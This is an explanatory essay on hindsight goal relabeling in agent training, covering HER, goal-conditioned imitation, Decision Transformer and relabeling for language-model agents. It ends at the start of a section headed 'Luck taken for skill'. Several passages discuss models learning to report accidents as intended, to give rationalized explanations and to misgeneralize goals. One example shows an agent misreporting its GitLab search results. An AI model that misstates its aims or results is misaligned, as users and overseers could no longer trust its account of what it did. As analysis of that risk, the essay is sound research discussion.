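# Relabeling outcomes as goals after the fact, and the risk of rationalized goals

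## What relabeling after the fact is, and why it might matter

Hindsight relabeling is a technique for training agents, which are programs that act in an environment step by step. It replaces the goal in the record of an attempt with something the agent happened to achieve, then trains the agent on that record as a success. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Most attempts at a hard task fail, especially early on, and relabeling lets the agent learn from those failures. Robotics researchers have relied on it since 2017, and developers now apply it to language models that browse websites and run errands in simulated homes. Its use with language models raises the question of whether this training teaches a model to treat whatever it achieved as what it was trying to do, a concern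 that hardly arose with robot arms.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the technique with an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A language model receives the instruction "cool some cup and put it in cabinet". It goes to a closed microwave, later takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts it in the fridge, and fails to complete the task. A second, larger language model then reads the whole record and is told to list every goal from a fixed set of types that the agent completed along the way. It lists only one, putting a mug in a fridge, and the record enters the training data as a demonstration of how to do that.

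The new label is true, since the mug is in the fridge and the agent put it there. Only the instruction has changed. Whether the agent meant to put the mug in the fridge is less clear than it looks, because the usual way to cool something in ALFWorld is to put it in a fridge, take it out again and carry it to its place. If the model took the mug for a suitable cup, the new label may present one step of its plan as the whole plan. Li and colleagues also describe a less ambiguous toy case, in which an agent sent to a blue flag ends up at a red one.

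### Goals, policies and rewards

A trajectory is the record of what an agent observed and did in one attempt, including, for language models, what it wrote as its thoughts. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. In practice, it is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Such a policy can learn one job, but a goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same network can send the agent to the fridge under one goal and to the cabinet under another. A goal-conditioned policy is usually written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in situation s under goal g.

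Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, use "commanding" a goal to mean having the agent act towards it, so the commanded goal is the one the agent had when it acted. An achieved goal is one that the outcome satisfies, whether or not it was commanded. In the kitchen example, the commanded goal was a cooled cup in a cabinet, and the achieved goal was a mug in a fridge.

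A reward is the number the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average return, which is the sum of future rewards. The designer has to decide what earns a reward. One option is to reward partial progress, such as moving a box closer to a target, but this takes skill and can go wrong. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried several distance-based rewards on a simulated robot arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the paper that made relabeling popular, and none of them led to a solution. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

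The other option is a sparse reward, which changes only when the agent completes the task. Such a reward is easy to write down but hard to learn from. *Hindsight policy gradients* (Rauber, Mutz and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that must travel to a particular city. If the agent is unlikely to get there by chance, it will almost never see a reward, even though it visits plenty of other cities on the way and could have learned how to reach those. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a starker example, in which the agent faces a row of bits and each action flips one of them. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With forty bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent will in practice receive −1 at every step. Adding curiosity does not help, because the agent already visits varied patterns and there are too many of them.

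### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate their remedy, Hindsight Experience Replay, with a missed hockey shot. The puck goes past the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns little more than that these movements do not score. A person can also learn that the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight Experience Replay adds that second lesson to the training data. In the kitchen example, one round works as follows.

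1. The agent acts under the commanded goal g, "cool some cup and put it in cabinet", with some randomness added so that it explores.
2. The program stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, as a bundle of situation, action, reward, next situation and g. Every reward is −1, because the agent never met the goal.
3. The program picks a goal g′ that the agent did reach, a mug in a fridge, and stores a second copy of each step with g′ in the place of g.
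4. It recomputes the rewards for the second copy. Steps before the mug is in the fridge still earn −1, and the step that puts it there earns 0.
5. The network trains on random batches from the buffer, which now holds both copies.

The original copy of the attempt stays in the training data, so the network is trained on the attempt both as a failure at cooling a cup and as a success at putting a mug in a fridge. Later methods often keep only the copy labeled a success.

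Swapping the goal is legitimate here for a reason that fits in one line. Rauber and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory under a goal as

p(trajectory | g) = p(s₁) × the product, over all steps t, of π(aₜ | sₜ, g) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The goal g appears only in the factors for the agent's choice of action, not in the last factor, which describes how the world responds. A fridge door opens or sticks regardless of the agent's errand, so a step recorded on one errand is sound evidence about fridges for any other. The method also needs a way to compute the reward for any goal and a way to find a goal that a given situation satisfies. Both are trivial for a robot arm moving a box, since the goal is a position for the box and the achieved goal is wherever the box is. A kitchen described in text has no such formula, so Li and colleagues use a second language model.

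The simplest rule for choosing the relabeled goal g′ takes the final state of the attempt. A rule called "future" takes a few random states from after the current step in the same attempt, "episode" takes random states from anywhere in the attempt, and "random" takes states from the whole of training so far. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the common practice as collecting, for each time t, the goals that the agent satisfied from t onwards, and using a relabeling rule to pick from that set. When the choice is restricted to later states, the action at least came before the relabeled goal was reached, and perhaps helped to bring it about.

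The "future" rule worked best in tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues, with four or eight extra goals per step. Performance fell above eight because too little of the buffer then carried the original goals. On the bit puzzle, a standard algorithm could handle up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. Another standard algorithm was tested on three tasks for the simulated arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air). It solved none of them without relabeling and all three almost perfectly with it, though it solved the sliding task only under the "future" rule. Relabeling helped even when the experimenters cared about only one goal and set no others.

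### Valuing an action and copying it

A relabeled trajectory can serve two quite different purposes, and much of the disagreement about relabeling depends on which one people have in mind.

Hindsight Experience Replay uses it to estimate how good actions are. The network learns a function Q(s, a, g), the return to expect from taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. For a relabeled step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a, g′) towards

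r + γ × max Q(s′, a′, g′),

where r is the recomputed reward, s′ the next situation, γ a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. This is off-policy learning: estimating how good actions are for one goal from data gathered while pursuing another. Nothing in it treats the recorded action as a wise one. The trip to the closed microwave appears in the relabeled record, and the network can learn that for the purpose of getting a mug into a fridge it was a waste of steps.

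The same data can also count against a goal. Matthews and colleagues describe a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. It is a successful example for "walk to the dentist", a useful but unsuccessful one for "walk to the gym", and a negative one for "walk to the office". Their own method updates the estimates for every goal in a finite list at once, with 512 goals in the larger of two versions of a game environment. Its loss function contains neither a commanded goal nor a relabeled one, so the method seems to involve no pretence about the agent's purpose. Matthews and colleagues trace the idea of updating for all goals from every step to work by Kaelbling in 1993.

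Rauber and colleagues applied hindsight to methods that adjust the policy directly, and kept the commanded goal in the calculation. They multiply each reward by the probability of the preceding actions under the new goal, divided by their probability under the commanded one. If the policy would rarely visit the microwave when asked to put a mug in a fridge, a trajectory that visits the microwave gets little weight as evidence about the fridge goal. This correction requires a record of the goal the agent actually had.

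The other use of relabeling is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions when given the outcome as its goal. Methods of this kind are called outcome-conditioned imitation. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observed that relabeling lets a program treat a poor agent's action as an expert's action for a different goal. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, gives the agent a goal, records the attempt, and turns every pair of moments in it into a training example: in situation sₜ, to be in situation sₜ₊ₕ after h steps, do aₜ. An attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The method trains the network to make the recorded actions more probable under these labels, collects new attempts with the improved policy, and repeats.

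It is not obvious that an agent can get better by imitating itself. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound:

J(π) ≥ J_copy(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J is the chance of reaching the commanded goal, J_copy is the score for matching the relabeled actions, T is the length of an attempt, and α is the largest gap between the new policy and the one that gathered the data; C does not depend on the new policy. As long as the policy changes slowly, better copying raises a lower bound on J. The paper also proves that in an environment without randomness, a policy that copies perfectly is also the best at reaching goals, provided the data-gathering policy gave every action some probability. Arguments against relabeling rely heavily on what happens in environments with randomness.

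Their definition of success also allows the detour to the microwave, because the policy takes the number of remaining steps as an input and only has to be at the goal when those steps run out. Without that input, plain copying would teach the detour as part of putting a mug in a fridge. Li and colleagues also train by copying, but they have the relabeling model mark the actions that did nothing for the new goal, and they leave those actions out of the training signal.

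*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) applies the same relabeling to reward. The network receives a desired reward and a time limit as a command and learns which actions go with it, whereas an ordinary agent predicts rewards. To create training commands, the program takes the reward the agent collected between any two past moments and records it as the amount the agent had to collect. A single trial of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples, some of which record accidental outcomes. In a version where the network has memory, the program also rewrites the earlier commands that the network reads back while acting, so that they match what happened. In Schmidhuber's words, the network "always acts as if its life so far has been perfect", because the history it reads contains no record of falling short of a command.

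In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the architecture behind GPT models for copying. They write a trajectory as a sequence of situations and actions, insert the total reward still to come before each situation, and train the network to predict the next action. At test time, the user enters the total reward they want, and the program subtracts rewards as they arrive. In one demonstration, the network was trained on random walks through a graph that had no destination in mind. When given the highest possible total reward as its target, it still produced shortest paths to the goal.

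Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021) explain in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* why relabeling works with data from any source. The target can be any description of how a trajectory turned out, such as its last state, its total reward or the whole sequence. The distance between target and result is then zero, so the recorded actions are by definition optimal for that target. Furuta and colleagues add that value estimation suits only some of these descriptions, mainly goals and task rewards, whereas copying the recorded actions works with all of them because it skips the hard optimization.

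Copying recorded actions is simpler than value learning, but it doesn't always work better. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that value learning beat copying on relabeled data, and that a simple mix of the two did worse than value learning alone. Copying helped only for actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, according to the value estimates. Lei and colleagues combine the two methods in an objective that rewards high estimated value and pulls the policy towards the recorded actions under relabeled goals. A single system can therefore use both methods, and it may be necessary to check the loss function to tell whether it does.

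### The worry

In relabeling, as Zhang and Stadie put it, the agent may "pretend post hoc" that it was aiming for whichever states it reached. For a robot arm this is only a figure of speech, because its goal is three coordinates and it never has to explain what it wanted. But relabeling is now also used for language-model agents, in the work of Li and colleagues, in Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, and in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, among others. In *RELACE* (2026), which scores how much credit each action deserves, the hindsight prompt gives the model the task of reaching the exact observation with which the attempt ended. A language model receives its goal in words, and it also uses words to plan, describe itself and give reasons, so changing the stated goal could affect much more than its next action.

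Relabeling might affect which goals a model pursues in new situations. Suppose a user asks it to cool a cup in a kitchen unlike any in training. If the model learned by copying many half-finished errands, each relabeled to name only the part that was done, it might put the cup in the fridge and stop. Or it might do exactly as asked, because the labels in training always matched what was done and so it learned to take instructions literally. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant. Whether relabeling makes this more or less likely is an open question.

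Training on relabeled data could keep a model from saying truthfully what it meant to do. Asked about the mug, an honest agent would mention the cup and the cabinet. In purely relabeled data, however, the instruction always matches the outcome, so a model trained on enough of it could learn to infer its purpose from the result. It would then report every accident as intentional. The 2017 replay buffer is less likely to teach this habit because it also keeps the failures under their original goals.

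Reasons written after an act may not match the reasons that produced it. Suppose an agent's written thoughts are about finding a cup, but its behavior is relabeled with a goal about a mug in a fridge. The thoughts make little sense under the new label, so a developer could be tempted to generate new ones that fit. Those would be rationalizations, which are beliefs and aims that would have made the act reasonable but were constructed afterwards. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the behavior, and a model trained on rationalizations may learn to give them to its users.

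There are roughly four views on relabeling. Some people think it leaves the agent's goals unchanged, because it teaches the agent which actions lead to which outcomes and the agent still does what it is told. Critics answer that relabeling presents accidents as purposes, and that a learner who mistakes luck or error for intent will act badly as a result. Others doubt that the original instruction has any special authority. They think an agent's goals are what an observer infers from its actions, so a label written afterwards may be more accurate than the instruction. A fourth group cares less about whether a label is accurate than about what a model learns from it, and wants developers to choose labels for their effect on later behavior.

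## The view that a new label leaves the agent's aims alone

People who see relabeling as harmless think of it as record-keeping. The walker who passed the dentist can write down the route without pretending that the dentist was the destination. Matthews and colleagues compare a goal to a lens for viewing an experience, and changing the lens does not change what happened. On this view, a network can learn about its environment from a relabeled trajectory, but the new label does not settle what the agent wanted.

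### What a recorded step is evidence of

The argument begins with the environment, which responds to what the agent does and not to why. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore let a program replay any trajectory with any goal, provided that the learning algorithm is off-policy, since the agent would have acted differently under the new goal. In the target that such an algorithm uses for a new goal g′,

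r(s′, g′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′, g′),

the reward depends only on whether the new situation s′ satisfies g′, and the other term estimates how well an agent could do from there if it pursued g′. The commanded goal appears in neither. The update answers a conditional question (how good would this action be for someone who wanted g′?), and the answer is the same whether the agent wanted g′, wanted something else or was moving at random.

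Relabeling does not turn a poor action into a good one. For example, suppose that every step earns −1 except the one that puts the mug in the fridge, which earns 0 and ends the task, and that γ is 0.98. An agent at the coffee machine with the mug in its hand goes to the microwave, then to the fridge, and puts the mug in. Under the label "put a mug in a fridge", going straight to the fridge has a value of −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, while going to the microwave first has a value of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The network therefore still learns that the detour was a mistake, even though the attempt counts as a success.

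The commanded goal does affect which steps end up in the data. An agent that only gets fridge errands will learn little about cabinets. This leaves a gap in the evidence but doesn't make any of it false.

Matthews and colleagues observe what should happen if this argument is right. They train two networks on the same experience, one that estimates values for every goal at once and one that takes the commanded goal as input. Sometimes the agent accidentally reaches a hard goal that nobody commanded, and the all-goals network forms a rough estimate of how to reach it. When that goal is later commanded, the estimate is sometimes enough for the agent to succeed, which gives the other network its first commanded success to learn from. The agent thus learns to reach on command a goal it first reached by accident.

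Imitation learning is harder to defend in this way because its update takes no maximum over next actions, so nothing in it corrects a poor choice. The main relabeling methods for language-model agents rely on imitation, so defending them requires a different argument or extra safeguards.

### Whether an agent that takes its goal as input has goals of its own

Another argument concerns the policy rather than the update. If the same network does fridge tasks under one input and cabinet tasks under another, it may have no goal of its own. Training on more pairs of goals and behavior would then improve its response to each goal it is given without creating a persistent one.

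The pseudonymous writer porby develops a version of this idea in *FAQ*, a LessWrong post about what porby calls "goal agnostic" systems. Such a system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, only a mapping from inputs to outputs. The main example is a language model that predicts text. It can continue a conversation as any of a vast number of characters, some of whom have strong desires, but the process that predicts the next word has no preference about whether any of them succeeds. This condition is weak on its own, as porby shows with a machine that does nothing when its switch is in one position and tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can when the switch is in the other. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but it is still dangerous. So porby also requires that a random sample of the system's behavior have a negligible chance of being a dangerous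 optimizer.

The post is not about relabeling, and its argument suits some relabeling methods better than others. To the question of whether "goal agnostic" means an optimizer with a swappable goal, porby answers "Nope!" A network that learns by Hindsight Experience Replay looks a lot like that kind of optimizer, since it picks whichever action has the highest estimated value for the current goal. The Decision Transformer, which copies, is closer to porby's predictors. By Bayes' rule, its choices follow

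P(action | outcome) ∝ P(outcome | action) × P(action),

so an action that was rare in the training data tends to stay rare even when it would help. Some forum writers find this reassuring. If the players in the training data rarely disabled their off switch, a network that imitates them will rarely disable its own, even when doing so would raise its score. Others reply that a user who asks for a higher score than any in the data may get the rare action after all.

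The bookkeeping view relies on two arguments, and no single method fully supports both. The argument that the labels don't describe intent is stronger for value learning, while the argument that the network has no aims is stronger for copying.

In the discussion under *FAQ*, one commenter worried that a powerful system with no goals might do irreversible harm because it did not care enough to check its actions. In reply, porby agreed and described this as a failure to narrow the system down to a sufficiently careful agent. Another commenter imagined a trading firm that wants an autonomous agent and can leave others to bear the consequences of the agent's illegal trades. In that case, porby expected many small, visible failures before any large one, but offered no guarantee.

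The concession from porby that matters most for relabeling is that the agent people build on top of a goal agnostic system is "almost certainly not going to be well-described as goal agnostic itself". porby still thinks the distinction matters, because two systems can play the same winning chess and behave very differently elsewhere. But users deal with the agent that has been given the instruction. If relabeling has changed how a model responds to "cool some cup", that change affects them even if the underlying network has no preferences about cups.

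### Copying only the steps that served the new goal

Language-agent researchers have mostly defended relabeling by showing that it can work in practice. Hindsight Supervised Learning, the method Li and colleagues used in the kitchen example, is meant to keep the benefits of copying without the detours. The agent is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the relabeler is the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The agent first learns from correct demonstrations. Then, at each training step, it attempts 18 tasks, and the relabeler lists every goal achieved in each attempt, including goals achieved on the way to a successful finish. Each goal goes into the training data with the part of the record that led up to it. The program keeps only the latest 100 relabeled examples, so the labels always describe recent behavior.

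The relabeler's marks for relevant actions (z = 1) and irrelevant ones (z = 0) act as a mask in the loss, which for a relabeled example of T steps is

−(1/T) × the sum, over all steps t, of zₜ × log π(aₜ | history, g′).

The model still reads about the trip to the microwave as part of the history, but training does not make the trip more likely.

Relabeled data also contains far too many easy goals, because an agent often puts objects in places but rarely examines something under a lamp by accident. Li and colleagues therefore sample each example in proportion to (n/T)^0.8 × n, where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the number of steps in the record. A 20-step record with 12 relevant actions gets a weight of about 8, and a 5-step record with 4 relevant actions gets about 3.3. The final loss gives relabeled examples a weight of 0.3 and correct demonstrations a weight of 0.7.

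Both techniques follow from an upper bound that Li and colleagues prove on the gap between the agent and an ideal expert:

gap ≤ L_expert + C × κ × √(L_hindsight / 2) + C × δ.

The two L terms measure how badly the agent fits the demonstrations and the relabeled data. κ is large when the relabeled data underrepresents situations that the expert would visit, δ measures how far the relabeled behavior departs from the expert's, and C grows with the length of the task. Reweighting is meant to reduce κ, and masking is meant to reduce δ. The bound has no term for what the agent was trying to do when it acted, which is consistent with the bookkeeping view.

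In ALFWorld, adding the method to ordinary training on demonstrations raised success from 82.1% to 93.6% in familiar rooms and from 78.4% to 97.8% in new ones. Over three runs, success in new rooms averaged 75.9% without the method and 96.3% with it. On a simulated shopping site, where each attempt can achieve only one goal, the average score rose only from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100. When the relabeler acted as the agent, it solved only 20.9% of the tasks in new rooms, which supports the assumption that recognizing an outcome is easier than achieving it.

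The mask was essential when demonstrations were scarce. With 800 demonstrations, ordinary training solved 55.2% of the tasks in new rooms and the full method solved 83.6%. Without the mask, the method solved only 58.2%, so a true label alone barely helped. With all 3,200 or so demonstrations, the unmasked version reached 90.3%, probably because a better agent makes fewer useless moves for the network to copy. A true label alone seems to be enough for copying only if the behavior was already reasonably efficient for the new goal.

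### Keeping the failure on record

AgentHER, the method in Ding's paper, works on stored attempts and does not need the agent to act again. It has four stages.

1. A failure detector sorts attempts by what went wrong and discards those with nothing to salvage, including ones in which the agent invented observations or contradicted itself. It gives the rest a weight w between 0.3 and 1.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved and found out, using only facts that appear in the observations.
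3. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a natural-sounding request that the attempt would satisfy and scores its own confidence. Another, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the request against the record. Both must normally reach a set level of confidence, and the writer gets up to three tries. A fallback lets in some requests that passed only a lower bar with the writer.
4. The last stage turns the accepted pairs of request and trajectory into training data.

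Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. GPT-3.5-turbo, a deliberately weak model, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at 612 of the tasks, and 2,144 of the failures were relabeled with new requests. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was then tested on 200 different tasks. It solved 17.8% of them after training on the successes alone, and 26.5% with the relabeled failures added. Both scores are well below the 50% to 65% that Ding cites for existing specialised systems, so the difference between them is more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, from 22.3% to 29.9%.

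Ding also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Success on held-out tasks | Share of accepted labels that human raters found invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
| Failures with a random request as the new label | 20.4% | not reported |
| No confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| No preference pairs | 24.0% | 2.9% |
| One judge instead of two | 25.7% | 5.9% |
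| Full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Accurate labels clearly help, but the results with random labels are a little hard to explain on the bookkeeping view. Ding counts random labels as harmful because training with them scored 6.1 points below the full method, yet it still scored 2.6 points above training on successes alone. If a label matters only because it is true, attaching random requests to trajectories should teach nothing useful. Part of the gain may come from extra practice at operating websites, whatever the goal.

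The preference pairs answer the charge that relabeling forgets failure. They use direct preference optimization, a training method that makes one item in a pair more probable relative to the other. Usually the pair consists of two answers to one request. Ding instead pairs one trajectory τ with two requests, preferring the new request g′ and rejecting the original g. The loss for each pair is

−w × log σ( β × [ log(π(τ | g′) / π₀(τ | g′)) − log(π(τ | g) / π₀(τ | g)) ] ),

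where π₀ is the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the trajectory becomes more likely under the new request or less likely under the original. The model therefore learns that the same behavior suits one request and fails the other, which fits Ding's description of success as "task-relative, not trajectory-absolute".

These pairs are a better record of failure than a warning label. When Ding trained the model on the same failures under their original requests, it solved 13.9% of the tasks, and adding a note that the attempt had failed raised this only to 14.5%. But the pairs are still crude, because they mark the whole trajectory as a failure at the original request, including any steps that were right, and don't show what went wrong.

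Some methods keep no record of failure. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) takes failed attempts at arithmetic problems out of the batch and changes the target in each prompt to the result the model reached. If the target was 24 and the model's steps came to 21, the target becomes 21. The relabeled attempts then join the original successes, and the model never learns that its steps were wrong for 24.

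### Acting on the new goal and keeping the old one

One way to avoid questions about intent is to have the agent try again. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system that stores lessons in a written knowledge base without changing the model's weights. When an attempt fails, a language model summarizes it and writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts the new task from scratch and is graded again. About half of the failures become successes. The label in these records matches the agent's intended task because it is the task the agent was told to do. The extra runs and summaries add about 40% to the number of model calls needed to build the knowledge base.

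On OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, relabeling raised one agent's success rate from 56.8% to 61.7%. Success rose from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer-service tasks and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. Kirtania and colleagues' explanation shows that a label can have a large effect even when it is true. A language model extracts lessons from each attempt and its grade. The lessons from a failed attempt are about what went wrong, but if similar behavior passes under a new task, they become advice to follow. Keeping some failures in the data, about a third of the total, guards against overconfidence.

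Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original goal in training throughout. They work with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They start from a standard algorithm that runs eight attempts at one instruction and scores each attempt relative to the group average. If all eight fail, each scores the same as the average, so the robot learns nothing.

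When a group does poorly, the method shows a video of one failed attempt to a vision-language model and asks what the robot did. The model can answer "Nothing". Otherwise it writes a new instruction, and all eight attempts receive a score for that instruction: 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unsure. The training objective becomes

L_original + λ × min(L_hindsight, c),

where λ sets the weight of the relabeled group and c limits its influence. The exact correction that Rauber and colleagues proposed for the change of goal multiplies probability ratios over all the steps so far. On the robot's long attempts, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to learn from. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step,

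π(a | observation, g′) / π_old(a | observation, g),

and accept a small bias in return. The commanded goal g remains in the denominator, so the calculation still takes account of what the robot was told to do.

In simulation, the method matched the standard algorithm's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm that had to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard algorithm.

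The best evidence for the bookkeeping view comes from a simulated robot that had to close a microwave but often went for a mug instead. The relabeled data included instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave". As the robot's success at closing the microwave rose from 0% to 94%, the rate at which it went for the mug under the original command fell to 0%. If relabeling had given it a general interest in mugs, it should have kept reaching for them. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell from 94% to 0%, which shows that the robot needed instructions that matched its behavior.

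However, this experiment covered one task, and the original objective was active throughout. Once some attempts to close the door succeeded, that objective also penalized reaching for the mug. The experiment therefore does not show whether relabeled data alone would have kept the goals separate. In a related comparison on another set of tasks, a method that imitated relabeled attempts reached only 1.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 22.8% and the new method 29.1%.

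### What the view has to assume

The bookkeeping argument works only if the program can compute the reward for g′ correctly. That is easy in arithmetic, and in the game that Matthews and colleagues use, where the program can check every goal from what the agent observes. For most tasks in language, another model has to judge. Ding estimates how much error this allows. If a share p of the labels is right, each right label brings a benefit Δ and each wrong one does harm ε, then the expected gain is

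p × Δ − (1 − p) × ε.

Human raters found that labels on WebArena were 97.1% accurate. At that accuracy, relabeling would do more good than harm unless a wrong label did more than 33 times as much harm as a right one did good. Li and colleagues found 90% accuracy in a check of 200 examples, which would lower that threshold to 9 times.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but relabeling errors may well be biased in one direction. In one mislabeled example from Li and colleagues, the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge, but the relabeler credited it with putting a cool tomato in the fridge. Many errors like that would teach a model to treat a partly completed task as complete.

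One of Ding's worked examples, which both judges accepted, is also doubtful. The user wanted a list of open issues on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for those with recent updates, and got 8. It then reported that there were 8 open issues and none were stale, although its own counts imply that three were. Ding treats this as a sound search that found no stale issues, and the new request asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. The full list of 11 appears in the record, but the agent's final answer is wrong under either request.

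Even a correct reward does not guarantee a useful lesson. When chance affects outcomes, a true label can credit an action that was only lucky. Li and colleagues also point out that an unintended goal may be useless to users or even malicious, and they suggest filtering out such goals.

The view also assumes that training uses the label as a query, not as a record of intent. In value learning this is true by construction, since g′ only selects which estimate to update. The assumption is also fairly safe where the commanded goal remains available, as in the original replay buffer, Ding's rejected requests and the robot's probability ratios. It is less safe with ordinary copying. AgentHER's supervised examples are conversations in which the user makes the new request and the assistant replies with reasoning reconstructed from an attempt at the old one. Nothing in the conversation indicates that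 the request was added afterwards, so the model is trained on it in the same form as a conversation in which a person really made that request.

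## The view that relabeling presents accidents as purposes

Zhang and Stadie wrote that an agent "may pretend post hoc" about its goals, and they presented this as a useful way to supply it with demonstrations. Critics see the pretense as a problem. A demonstration normally shows how to produce a result, but a relabeled record may only show what the agent was doing when the result happened to occur. A network that copies such records will learn to repeat behavior that had little to do with the result.

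Zhang and Stadie accept part of this criticism. They point out that an action is a good guide to reaching the next state but often a poor one for reaching later states. The problem gets worse when chance affects what happens.

### What copying learns from an outcome

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, outcome-conditioned imitation learns a simple proportion: of all the records with situation s and outcome e, the share in which the agent took action a. Bayes' rule splits this share into parts:

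π(a | s, e) = β(a | s) × P(e | s, a) / P(e | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often the agent took the action in that situation, whatever goal it had, and P(e | s, a) is how often the outcome followed. An agent that wants e should always take the action with the highest P(e | s, a). Because the denominator is the same for every action, a copying agent instead takes each action in proportion to β(a | s) times P(e | s, a). It therefore tends to keep rare actions rare, which may be reassuring for safety but is a defect for reaching e.

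Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible goals. Action 1 reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.4, and action 2 does the reverse. The program commands both goals equally often. The best policy takes action 1 for goal 1 and action 2 for goal 2, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

Now let an agent that already follows this policy make 1,000 attempts, and relabel each with the goal it reached. The agent takes each action 500 times. Action 1 leads to goal 1 in 300 attempts, and action 2 leads there in 200. Of the 500 records labeled "goal 1", 60% therefore show action 1 and 40% show action 2. A network that copies them takes the right action only 60% of the time, and its chance of success is

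0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Guessing would give 50%, so one round of training has removed most of the agent's advantage over guessing. More rounds don't help, because the new policy still takes both actions equally often overall and each round produces the same proportions.

Every label in this example is true. The problem is the 200 records in which the agent aimed for goal 2, took the right action for it, and reached goal 1 by bad luck. Relabeling turns these records into demonstrations of how to reach goal 1. If each action always reached its own goal, there would be no such records and copying would work perfectly.

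### Habits that carry over from other goals

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains the failure by splitting each round of training into two steps. An averaging step blends the agent's policies for all its goals into one policy that ignores the goal. An improvement step then makes each action more or less likely according to its value for a given goal. The improved policy is always at least as good as the blend, but the blend can be much worse than the agent's original policies. In the two-action example, averaging lowers success from 60% to 50%, and improvement raises it only to 52%.

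The paper proves that copying can fail to find the best policy, can leave the agent worse than it was before training, and can make it worse with every round. A larger network or more data would not fix this, because the problem is the proportions the network is copying. Two of the paper's authors, Eysenbach and Levine, had also worked on the paper by Ghosh and colleagues that proposed goal-conditioned supervised learning.

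Averaging does no harm when different goals take the agent through different situations, and it can help when they call for similar actions. It hurts when goals share situations but need different actions, and especially when the program commands some goals more than others. Suppose that goal 1 is the command nine times out of ten. The agent starts with the best policy, so it takes action 1 in 90% of attempts. When told to reach goal 2 after one round of training, it takes the wrong action with probability

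(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86,

and succeeds about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After many rounds it takes action 1 almost every time, whatever its instructions. Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small navigation task where the program commanded a blue goal nine times as often as an orange one. Copying produced a nearly optimal route to the blue goal but not to the orange one.

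Their repair trains a second network, π_N, to copy actions without seeing any goal, and uses it to cancel the averaging:

new policy(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s).

In the two-action example, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for the right action and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5. An agent that starts with the best policy keeps it, and one that starts by guessing takes the right action 60% of the time after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

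The repair needs β(a | s, e), the agent's behavior under the goal it was originally given, so the program must keep a record of that goal. To prove that the method works over many steps, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter that keeps a relabeled attempt only if the agent would have been about as likely to act that way under the new goal. They found the filter unnecessary in practice.

On the benchmark tasks from the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, the repair produced a median improvement of only 3%. The improvement rose to 62% when the experimenters made the goals uneven, and to 149% when they used data in which 95% of the actions were deliberately poor. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the original tasks happened to be easy because their goals and actions were spread so evenly. The glut of easy goals in Li and colleagues' household tasks suggests that language-agent data is unlikely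 to be as even.

### Luck taken for skill

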